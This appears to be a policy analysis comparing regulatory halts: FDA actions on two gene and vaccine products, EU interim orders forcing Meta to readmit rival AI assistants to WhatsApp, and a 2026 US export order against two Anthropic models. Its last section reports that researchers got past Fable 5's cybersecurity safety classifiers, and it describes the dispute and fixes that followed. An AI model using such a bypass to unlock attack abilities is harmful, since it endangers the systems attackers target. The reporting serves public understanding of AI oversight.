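Elevidys is Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. By July 2025 two boys who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment. A third patient, an adult, had died of the same cause in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy. *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025), from AABB, a professional association for blood and cell therapies, reported that both products used the same virus to carry the gene.

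The FDA asked Sarepta to voluntarily stop all shipments of Elevidys. In its *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025), dated July 18, Sarepta told patients' families that it had declined to stop them for patients who could still walk. It argued that the adult had received a different product, at a different dose, for a different disease.

The FDA did not suspend the licence. On the same day it announced that it had put Sarepta's trials for the other disease on hold and revoked the company's "platform technology designation", which it had granted the month before. It also made Sarepta's refusal public, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025), a patient organisation. Three days later Sarepta announced that it would pause all shipments from July 22. In a statement quoted by Clinical Trials Arena, its chief executive, Doug Ingram, told investors and patients that a "productive working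 relationship" with the FDA required the pause.

Sarepta depended on the FDA for its other trials and for a new Elevidys safety label, which the agency was then reviewing. An agency with that much control over a company's future rarely needs a formal order. Pressure also worked faster than the imminent-hazard power had in 1977, since shipments stopped four days after Sarepta's refusal became public.

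An eight-year-old boy in Brazil had also died, but the FDA and the Brazilian authorities concluded that Elevidys was not responsible. By July 30, after a recommendation from the FDA, Sarepta had resumed shipments to patients who could walk, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). Shipments to those who could not walk stayed on hold while the FDA investigated the two earlier deaths. Sarepta had wanted roughly this division on July 18.

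Because the halt was formally voluntary, the FDA did not have to show that a trigger standard had been met, and Sarepta had no order to appeal. Nobody set a time limit or wrote down a condition for lifting the halt. The FDA reversed the broadest part of its request within two weeks. If it hadn't, Sarepta could have legally resumed shipments, but it would have risked angering the agency that would decide on its next products. The pause affected families in the same way a binding order would have.

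### Ixchiq: two regulators, one vaccine

Ixchiq protects against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and severe joint pain. It contains a weakened form of the live virus, and it caused a similar disease in some people, mostly older adults with chronic illnesses. The FDA approved it in 2023 under its accelerated pathway, which requires the company to confirm the benefit in later studies.

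In 2025 the EMA stopped vaccination of people aged 65 and over while it reviewed the reports, and on May 9 the FDA recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over. In July an EMA committee agreed to lift the age restriction. According to EMA's *Ixchiq* (2025), doctors were to use the vaccine, for patients of any age, only when there was a significant risk of chikungunya and after weighing the benefits and risks. The FDA lifted its pause on August 6 and required new labelling.

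Sixteen days later the FDA suspended the licence altogether. The decision followed four new reports of serious illness resembling chikungunya, all from outside the United States (Gardner, 2025, *FDA pulls license for chikungunya shot as safety reports mount*). The agency cited more than 20 serious reactions in total, including a death from brain inflammation that it attributed directly to the vaccine. It also said that studies had not yet confirmed the vaccine's benefit (AABB, 2025, *FDA Suspends BLA for Chikungunya Vaccine*). Because vaccines are biologics and fall under a separate law, the FDA's biologics centre could suspend the licence without a decision by the health secretary.

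The EMA published its decision to lift the age limit on September 12, three weeks after the American suspension. The two agencies had largely the same reports, and their decisions probably differed more because of the vaccine's benefit than its harm. The EU includes La Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, where chikungunya killed two elderly people in March 2025. Older people there are more likely to suffer side effects, but they have the most to gain from the vaccine. Few Americans are exposed to the disease at home.

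That explains why the FDA might be stricter, but not why it suspended the licence only 16 days after lifting the age limit. The FDA had used an age limit from May to August and could have brought it back. The suspension also took the vaccine away from younger adults, who had suffered few of the serious reactions. Morgan Lewis suggested that the decision might mean the FDA is newly willing to use its suspension power.

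### What drug regulators have that others lack

Drug regulators can halt trials and suspend licences because nobody may sell a new drug without their permission. The company has to hand over its evidence first, so when something goes wrong, the regulator already has a detailed file and knows whose licence to suspend. A regulator without an approval system has to find another law that lets it ban a product. The FDA can also stop a planned trial during its 30-day review, whereas AI companies in the United States submit new models for early review only voluntarily.

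Approval also determines who has to prove what. The *Defendants Supplemental Brief* (2026), filed by government lawyers in a case involving Louisiana, explains that US law allows the government to withdraw a drug if new clinical experience shows that it "is not shown to be safe". This is a much lower standard than proving the drug dangerous, and under it the company loses when the evidence is unclear. In practice, the presumption weakens once patients depend on a drug and the company has sales to defend. The FDA can hold an untested drug because a file is incomplete, yet phenformin stayed on general sale for a year after a unanimous vote against it.

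This presumption makes some patients wait for treatments that turn out to be safe. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy permanently lose muscle while a gene therapy is on hold. Regulators can reduce this harm with measures short of a ban. They can limit a drug to patients whom other treatments have failed, to people who can still walk, or to places where the disease is spreading. They can also make the company register everyone who takes it, or stop one trial while allowing another to continue.

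Most of these options work only because a doctor or pharmacist can refuse to supply the drug to a patient. A developer that hosts its own AI model can do something similar by checking who is asking and for what, but nobody can do this once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

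## Competition law: interim measures before a final decision

A company does not need a regulator's permission to change its terms or cut off a customer, so a competition authority usually hears about harmful conduct only after it has begun. EU cases on anti-competitive agreements and abuse of market power then last five years on average, according to Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025). By the end of a case, the rivals that the law should have protected may have gone out of business.

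Interim measures are temporary orders that protect a market until the authority decides the case. They address threats to competition, not to life, and often require a company to supply something rather than stop supplying it. In June 2026 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law alongside national authorities, used this power to order Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp free of charge.

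### The test for an interim order

Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the law that governs EU antitrust procedure, lets the European Commission order interim measures. The Commission must find an infringement "at first sight", meaning that the evidence so far points to a breach but does not yet prove one. The case must also be urgent because waiting would risk serious and irreparable damage to competition.

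The Commission can order interim measures only if competition is at risk, not just one company. Suppose a manufacturer stops supplying a shop and the shop goes bankrupt. The damage is serious and irreparable for the owner, but competition has hardly suffered if customers can buy the same goods from twenty other shops. The Commission could act if the shop had been the only one keeping prices down.

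The Commission's power to order interim measures predates the regulation. In 1979 Camera Care, a camera dealer, complained that the Swedish manufacturer Hasselblad had refused to supply it, and asked the Commission for an interim order. The Commission replied that it had no such power, because its procedural rules mentioned only final decisions. In January 1980 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed, reasoning that a company could otherwise act in the meantime in ways that made the final decision pointless. It also held that an interim order had to be urgent, temporary and no wider than necessary, and that the company had to be able to challenge it in court.

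The Camera Care ruling allowed an order to prevent serious harm to the complainant. Article 8, which has applied since May 2004, allows orders only to protect competition. The Commission acts on its own initiative, so a complainant cannot insist on an order. The order must run for a specified period, which the Commission can renew. It usually lasts until the final decision and, unlike an order grounding an aircraft, sets no condition for being lifted.

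An order to supply also has to specify who gets access, and at what price and quality. A regulator that writes those terms from scratch is close to running part of the business. It is much easier to require the terms the company offered before the dispute.

### IMS Health: an order on a weak case

In July 2001 the Commission tried to impose a new arrangement by ordering IMS Health, a US company, to license a map to its competitors. The map split Germany into 1,860 areas, and IMS used it to organise the data it sold on drug sales there. The Commission made the order because drug companies had built their sales teams around those areas and did not want data arranged in any other way.

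IMS owned the copyright in the map and had never licensed it to its competitors. The Commission argued that IMS had to share it with direct competitors who wanted to sell much the same service, which went further than earlier rulings had clearly allowed. IMS challenged the order in court, and a judge suspended it within a few months. The law firm Steptoe notes that the court found the Commission's legal assessment seriously open to doubt and the harm not irreparable. The Commission withdrew the order in 2003. By then a German court had ruled that competitors could develop similar maps of their own.

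If the order had stayed in force, competitors would have spent two years building businesses that relied on the map, and a later victory for IMS would have meant taking the map away from them and their customers. An interim order is supposed to keep the final decision open, but this one could easily have settled the matter in practice. Relying on a weak legal case was therefore riskier here than it would have been for an order that only preserved the existing arrangement.

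The Commission did not issue another interim order for 18 years. Between May 2004 and August 2024 it adopted 225 antitrust enforcement decisions, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024), and only one imposed interim measures. The defeat over IMS Health probably made the Commission more cautious, although the test in Article 8 is hard to meet anyway.

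### Broadcom: an order that led to a settlement

The one exception was the October 2019 order against Broadcom, a US chipmaker. Broadcom's contracts gave six manufacturers of television boxes and modems incentives to buy all or nearly all of certain chips from it. Less than four months after opening formal proceedings, the Commission ordered the company to stop applying those terms. (The Commission's press release on Meta misdates the order to 2009.)

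This order was much safer than the one against IMS Health, because Broadcom did not have to hand anything to a competitor and its customers could still choose its chips. A year later the company promised to avoid such terms for several years, the Commission made the promise binding, and the case ended without a ruling on whether Broadcom had broken the law.

According to Steptoe, the Commission also took the view in this case that its power to act urgently covers harm that builds up gradually, as well as immediate threats. Rivals that lose one contract after another may be too weak to recover by the time of a final decision, even if no single loss threatens their survival. That reasoning later helped the Commission against Meta, although no court had tested it because of the settlement.

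### Meta: from a ban to a fee

Until late 2025, people could use WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, to write to AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Perplexity and Luzia, a smaller assistant from Spain. AI companies offered these assistants through the WhatsApp for Business API, an interface that connects a company's own systems to WhatsApp so that, for example, a shop can confirm an order.

On October 15, 2025, Meta announced new terms that banned general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. The ban took effect on January 15, 2026, and left Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one on WhatsApp. Shops and travel agents could still use the interface to talk to their customers. The maker of the assistant Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival were among those who complained to the Commission, according to GDN Online.

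Italy's competition authority acted first. It extended an existing investigation of Meta to the new terms and about a month later, on December 24, ordered Meta to suspend them. The order came three weeks before the ban took effect. It protected access for Italy's 37 million WhatsApp users, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. Meta responded by letting AI companies stay on WhatsApp in Italy for a fee, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Brazil's authority issued its own order on January 12, but a federal court suspended it soon after at Meta's request.

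The Commission opened proceedings on December 4 and sent Meta a statement of objections on February 9, more than three weeks after the ban took effect. The statement sets out the Commission's case and gives Meta a chance to reply. The Commission left Italy out because of the order there.

On March 4 Meta readmitted its rivals in the rest of the EU, again for a fee. The Commission looked at the fee's practical effect, and Ribera (2026), the commissioner responsible for competition, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that it was too high for competitors to sustainably pay. If she was right, the fee was a hollow remedy, a measure that meets a demand on paper but leaves the danger largely in place. The price would keep the same companies off WhatsApp as the ban had.

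The February objections concerned the ban, so the Commission also had to set out its case against the fee and let Meta respond. It sent Meta a supplementary statement of objections on April 15, the date given in Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. In May Meta offered free access for one month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission issued the order on June 9, 97 days after Meta announced the fee.

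| Authority | Date of order | Days after Meta announced the ban | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | December 24, 2025 | 70 | Meta let rivals stay for a fee |
| Brazil | January 12, 2026 | 89 | A federal court suspended the order |
| European Commission | June 9, 2026 | 237 | Meta appealed |

### What the Commission ordered

Meta had five working days to readmit the assistants on the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, when access was free. It must keep those terms until the final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first. The main investigation continues, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

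Choosing the old terms spared the Commission from working out a fair price and made compliance easy to check, since any new fee for something that used to be free would break the order. Ribera stressed that Meta did not have to build anything new. In that respect the order resembles the A320 rollback.

If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Meta's 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, so the fine could reach about $20 billion and the daily penalty about $27 million. After the deadline passed, however, Steptoe noted that there was still no public confirmation that Meta had restored access.

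### How strong the case against Meta is

The Commission believes Meta has probably dominated messaging apps in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. People choose WhatsApp because the people they know already use it, which makes it hard for them to leave and for a new app to start.

It also matters that the assistants previously had access. As Steptoe explains, a dominant company that has never let its competitors use a facility generally has to do so only if they cannot compete without it. Withdrawing access it has already granted can more easily count as abuse. This gives the Commission a stronger case than in 2001, when it wanted IMS to grant its competitors a licence they had never had.

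The weaker part of the case is the claim of irreparable harm. Meta argued that AI assistants did not need WhatsApp because they have their own apps and websites. The Commission replied that the market was at an early stage, when small companies can still challenge large ones, and that losing a major route to users could hold them back permanently. An assistant with more users earns more and gathers more data for improving its product, so an early lead can grow. Irreparable harm is plausible for a small company such as Luzia, but much less so for OpenAI, which is very unlikely to collapse without WhatsApp.

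In ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), Meta complained that OpenAI and other giants would get a paid product for free, and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". The Commission could have limited free access to small companies, but it would have had to decide which companies counted as small, and Meta could still have shut out the strongest competitors to its own assistant. Still, Meta is right that the order helps some companies that need no protection.

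The Commission published the full text of its decision on October 20, 2026. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that technical pressures justified keeping the assistants out, that the fee had given them meaningful access again, and that they did not need WhatsApp.

Meta appealed in August 2026 to the General Court, the EU court that hears such challenges first, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, so the company must ask the court separately for a suspension, as IMS did, and show that it needs urgent protection. That may be harder for Meta, because carrying other companies' messages temporarily costs it money, whereas IMS would have had to share its copyright.

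A ruling on the appeal may not come for years. The final decision on Meta's conduct is separate, and the Commission will have to prove its case to the full standard. Steptoe expects the outcome to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to the assistants or merely attractive, and whether excluding them eliminates effective competition. The Commission could therefore have been right to issue the interim order and still lose the main case.

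The interim order might also expire before the investigation ends, since it lasts three years at most and the average investigation takes five. Ribera hopes to finish within that time. If the Commission does not, it will have to show that renewing the order is necessary, or let Meta change its terms again before anyone has decided whether they were lawful.

### Why the Commission is slower than national authorities

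Some of the delay comes from the legal test. Gürer, Duval and Dibbits, lawyers at Linklaters, reported that 15 national authorities in the EU apply the Commission's test and 12 apply a less demanding one. Austria's test requires only prima facie evidence of an infringement, whether or not there is a risk of harm.

But this cannot explain Italy's lead, because Italian competition law also requires urgency and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Italy already had an investigation under way when Meta changed its terms, and its procedure is shorter. The Commission goes through largely the same steps for a temporary order as for a final one. Norton Rose Fulbright lists access to the Commission's file, written replies and an oral hearing. These steps let the company find mistakes in the case, but they also take time.

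In the Meta case, the Commission took 67 days from opening proceedings to send its objections and another 120 to issue the order. Meta's fee accounts for part of those 120 days. Even without the fee, the ban would almost certainly have been in force before the Commission acted, since it took effect 25 days before the first objections.

The Commission's speed matters less if a national authority can act first, as Italy's did, but that order covered only Italy. Stopping an AI company with users in ten EU countries would have taken ten national orders or one from the Commission, and Meta could have faced different terms in each country. The February objections left Italy out because it already had its own order. Norton Rose Fulbright describes this awkward solution as increasingly common.

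The Digital Markets Act, another EU law, would not obviously have helped. It imposes fixed duties on the largest technology companies, and the Commission can order interim measures under it only for an apparent breach of one of those duties. Steptoe argues that none of them applied. For example, the Act requires WhatsApp to open up to other messaging services, but not to AI assistants. According to Hausfeld, the Commission did use the Act in July 2026 to make Google give rival assistants equal access to features of its Android phones. Google has until August 2027 to make most of the changes.

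### The planned reform

The European Commission says its current procedure rules out interim measures in cases of "extreme" urgency. Its *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025) proposes two possible changes to Article 8, a different legal test and a faster procedure, and leaves open whether to adopt one or both.

Norton Rose Fulbright thought a much lower test was unlikely. It expected the Commission to concentrate on procedure, perhaps by merging some steps or, in particularly urgent cases, taking the company's reply only in writing. The Meta case supports focusing on procedure. Italy acted before the ban under a similar test, and nothing suggests that the Commission would have been much quicker without having to show irreparable harm, since it would still have had to hear Meta twice.

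A lower test would also make mistakes more likely. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, opposes easier interim measures on those grounds. Consumer groups want the Commission to use the power more often, and *Effective enforcement of antitrust proceedings* (2025), by their European federation, BEUC, recommends revising Article 8 for that purpose. According to Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026), many companies and law firms that answered the Commission's consultation particularly criticized orders without a prior hearing, which they feared would harm companies' legal certainty and reputations.

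A regulator could compromise by issuing the order first and hearing the company within days, as happens under Californian licensing law in emergencies. This suits an order to keep existing terms in place, which the regulator can cancel after a week with little harm, but it suits an order like the one against IMS Health much less well, because a competitor that has received the company's property cannot easily forget what it has learned.

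According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the Commission planned in December 2025 to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and consult the European Parliament late that year. Member states would agree the text from 2027. Until a new law takes effect, AI companies that lose access to a dominant platform in the EU will usually do better to complain to both the Commission and a national authority that acts quickly.

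## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Within three days, the US Commerce Department issued an order against them, and Anthropic took both models offline worldwide that night. The department relied on export law, which the government had never before used to control access to an AI model. By comparison, the European Commission took months to order Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp, which it did on the day the models were released.

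### From release to shutdown

According to Anthropic, the model underlying both products can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. A bank or power company can use that ability to find and repair its own flaws, but an attacker can use it to break in. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but its safety classifiers blocked requests that might help an attacker. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to bypass those safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military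 intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms because of a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of the company's models. Officials had also become uneasy about who was using an earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction for Fortune, relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

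In the days after the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They suggested he tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon, Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

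On Friday officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. The company did neither in that time. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline.

Lutnick's order barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence, wherever they were, and that included Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by cutting off Americans as well. Its other models stayed available.

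### Two accounts of the bypass

According to the government, the flaw was grave and Anthropic declined to fix it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, gave this account on X the next day. Tom's Hardware reported his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes another passage, in which Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quoted a senior official accusing Anthropic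 of "recklessness". It also reported that five companies besides Amazon had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

Anthropic described the bypass as narrow and said weaker models could match its results. On June 12, it wrote that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. After reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government for two weeks, it added that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call,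 only a demand to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

Anthropic and officials may have been talking about different things. Anthropic's comparison covers what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. Officials feared what an attacker might get out of it with more effort, and a demonstration on minor flaws cannot rule that out. But officials have published no evidence that the bypass went further. The most useful outside opinion comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), she concluded that they involved prompts designed to support defensive work and did not show mass exploitation. The public evidence favours Anthropic on what the researchers demonstrated, but how much more an attacker could have done with the same technique is still unknown.

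Both accounts of the phone calls could also be roughly true. Herrera and Nolan's source said that Anthropic responded to the ultimatum by arguing that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same. The company may have thought it was discussing whether a fix was necessary, while officials who had asked for a fix or a withdrawal within 90 minutes may have taken this as a refusal.

The bypass does not fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since that model's approved users already had most of the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the controls were also partly a response to suspicions that a group linked to China had used Mythos. If so, that would explain why officials cared about the list of partners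 as well as the classifiers.

The fullest official account on the record came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. At a House hearing he declined to confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own view of the risk of letting the model spread. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the department. If the government's evaluation included the reported bypass, it must have been quick, because Jassy spoke to Bessent only the day before the letter.

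### An export order as a halt

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. If BIS suspects, for example, that a Chinese buyer of American chipmaking equipment will pass it on to a weapons programme, it can write privately to the seller, who must then have a licence before shipping anything more to that buyer. BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or wait for comments. It has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment, often before broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

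Lutnick's letter to Anthropic became public because Bloomberg obtained a copy. The letter required a licence "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026) and cited two legal grounds.

The first was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the finding of unacceptable risk has a factual basis in the public record, since Anthropic had itself warned about Mythos's hacking abilities. But the firm knows of no precedent for using section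 744.22 to require a licence for every foreign person. Under the order, a Canadian accountant in Toronto needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Lutnick might have argued that a spy can pose as an accountant, but he gave no such reason in the letter.

The second ground was a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the clause before. The Act also requires consultation between agencies and public notice when the government identifies such a technology. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Kessler said at the July hearing that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and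 that an "is informed" letter did not require such a review.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both grounds require that Anthropic was exporting something. An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled blueprints to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law treats that as an export to India. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and it is why Lutnick's order covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

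Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Anthropic might have been exporting. The model's weights are the clearest case, but the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers. A control on the weights would therefore not have affected ordinary users, but it would have stopped some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from working, possibly including people who could have helped fix the bypass.

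The models' answers might count too. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could qualify. This theory fits the danger officials described, but it would cover only certain answers. Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

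The order cut off access itself. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. This suggests that House members thought existing law did not cover it.

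Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might respond. The department could point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this to its models. If access lets a competitor copy part of the technology, giving access begins to look like handing the technology over. The essay replies that programmers can also, with great effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

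The reply seems right as a reading of the rules. Distillation would also be a poor reason for this order, since it takes a very large number of questions, and Anthropic could have limited heavy users without cutting off everyone else. The department could argue more strongly that the old distinction no longer matches the danger, because an attacker who wants help breaking into a bank needs the model's answers, not its weights. That is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it doesn't show that the law already covered access in June.

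Most lawyers who commented doubted the order's legal basis. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". But Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the legal basis at least plausible on its face. A customer sued on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### How the models came back

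Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials the next day. Also that Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can provide. By Thursday Politico was reporting a possible deal, which would include the two sides developing a way to judge how dangerous a future jailbreak was.

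Mythos 5 came back first, while the controls on Fable 5 stayed as they were. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that a licence was no longer necessary for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place but did not describe them. He also kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

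On June 30, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day. It restored Mythos 5 more cautiously, continuing to coordinate with the government before giving other Glasswing partners access, although it no longer needed a licence.

The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The CyberScoop article *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the blocking rate as 99.9%. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic said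 it would try to reduce the extra false alarms the classifier causes in routine coding and debugging.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because Sacks described the earlier safeguards as failing. But the account comes from the company, which had a strong incentive to choose the most flattering phrase.

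In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). None of these commitments is specific to the bypass that had set off the halt. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

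Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

- It will give designated government partners early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, tell the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
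- It will set up dedicated teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, because in Anthropic's own tests weaker models could do the same. If officials had accepted such a scale before June, the two sides could have argued on June 12 about a score and checked it by running the same tests. They might still have disagreed about what the technique could do on harder targets.

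Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Relations had improved by September, when he told an interviewer, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company had "done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### Which parts of an order were there

Lutnick's letter clearly set out only one of the five parts of a halt, the scope. It cited a trigger standard but gave no evidence that the standard had been met, and the lifting condition, time limit and means of challenge were missing or incomplete.

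The trigger standard was the "unacceptable risk" in section 744.22. It is loose because it does not specify how likely the misuse must be, but drug regulators also work with broad phrases, such as "unreasonable and significant risk". The larger problem was that the department kept its evidence secret from both Anthropic and the public. The company said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. In their June 18 letter, the House members asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability.

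Anthropic argued that halting a model over a narrow bypass would set a standard that stops nearly every new frontier model, because none is free of jailbreaks. That follows if Anthropic described the bypass correctly. If officials were right that it opened up the model's full cyber abilities, the threshold for a halt was much higher, and most models would not reach it. As long as the evidence is secret, other developers cannot tell which standard applies to their new models.

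The scope was the clearest part of the order. Lutnick named two models and one group, foreign nationals, and covered every way of giving them access. In practice the order affected many more people, because Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from everyone else. The letter of June 26 shows that a narrower order was possible, at least for Mythos 5. The administration had already approved a list of organisations for the earlier Mythos model, so it could have limited Mythos 5 to an approved list from the start and let those organisations continue their defensive work. Fable 5, with hundreds of millions of potential users, had no such list.

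The June 12 letter set no condition for lifting the order. It told Anthropic how to apply for a licence through a government website, but not what would persuade the department to grant one. Officials gave different conditions elsewhere. One told Axios on June 12 that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). Sacks wrote a day later that the government wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the bypass. The government then reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could get around. Anthropic had no control over the first condition, could meet the second by training a classifier, and probably could not meet the third. FDA staff, by contrast, must list in writing what a company has to do to end a clinical hold.

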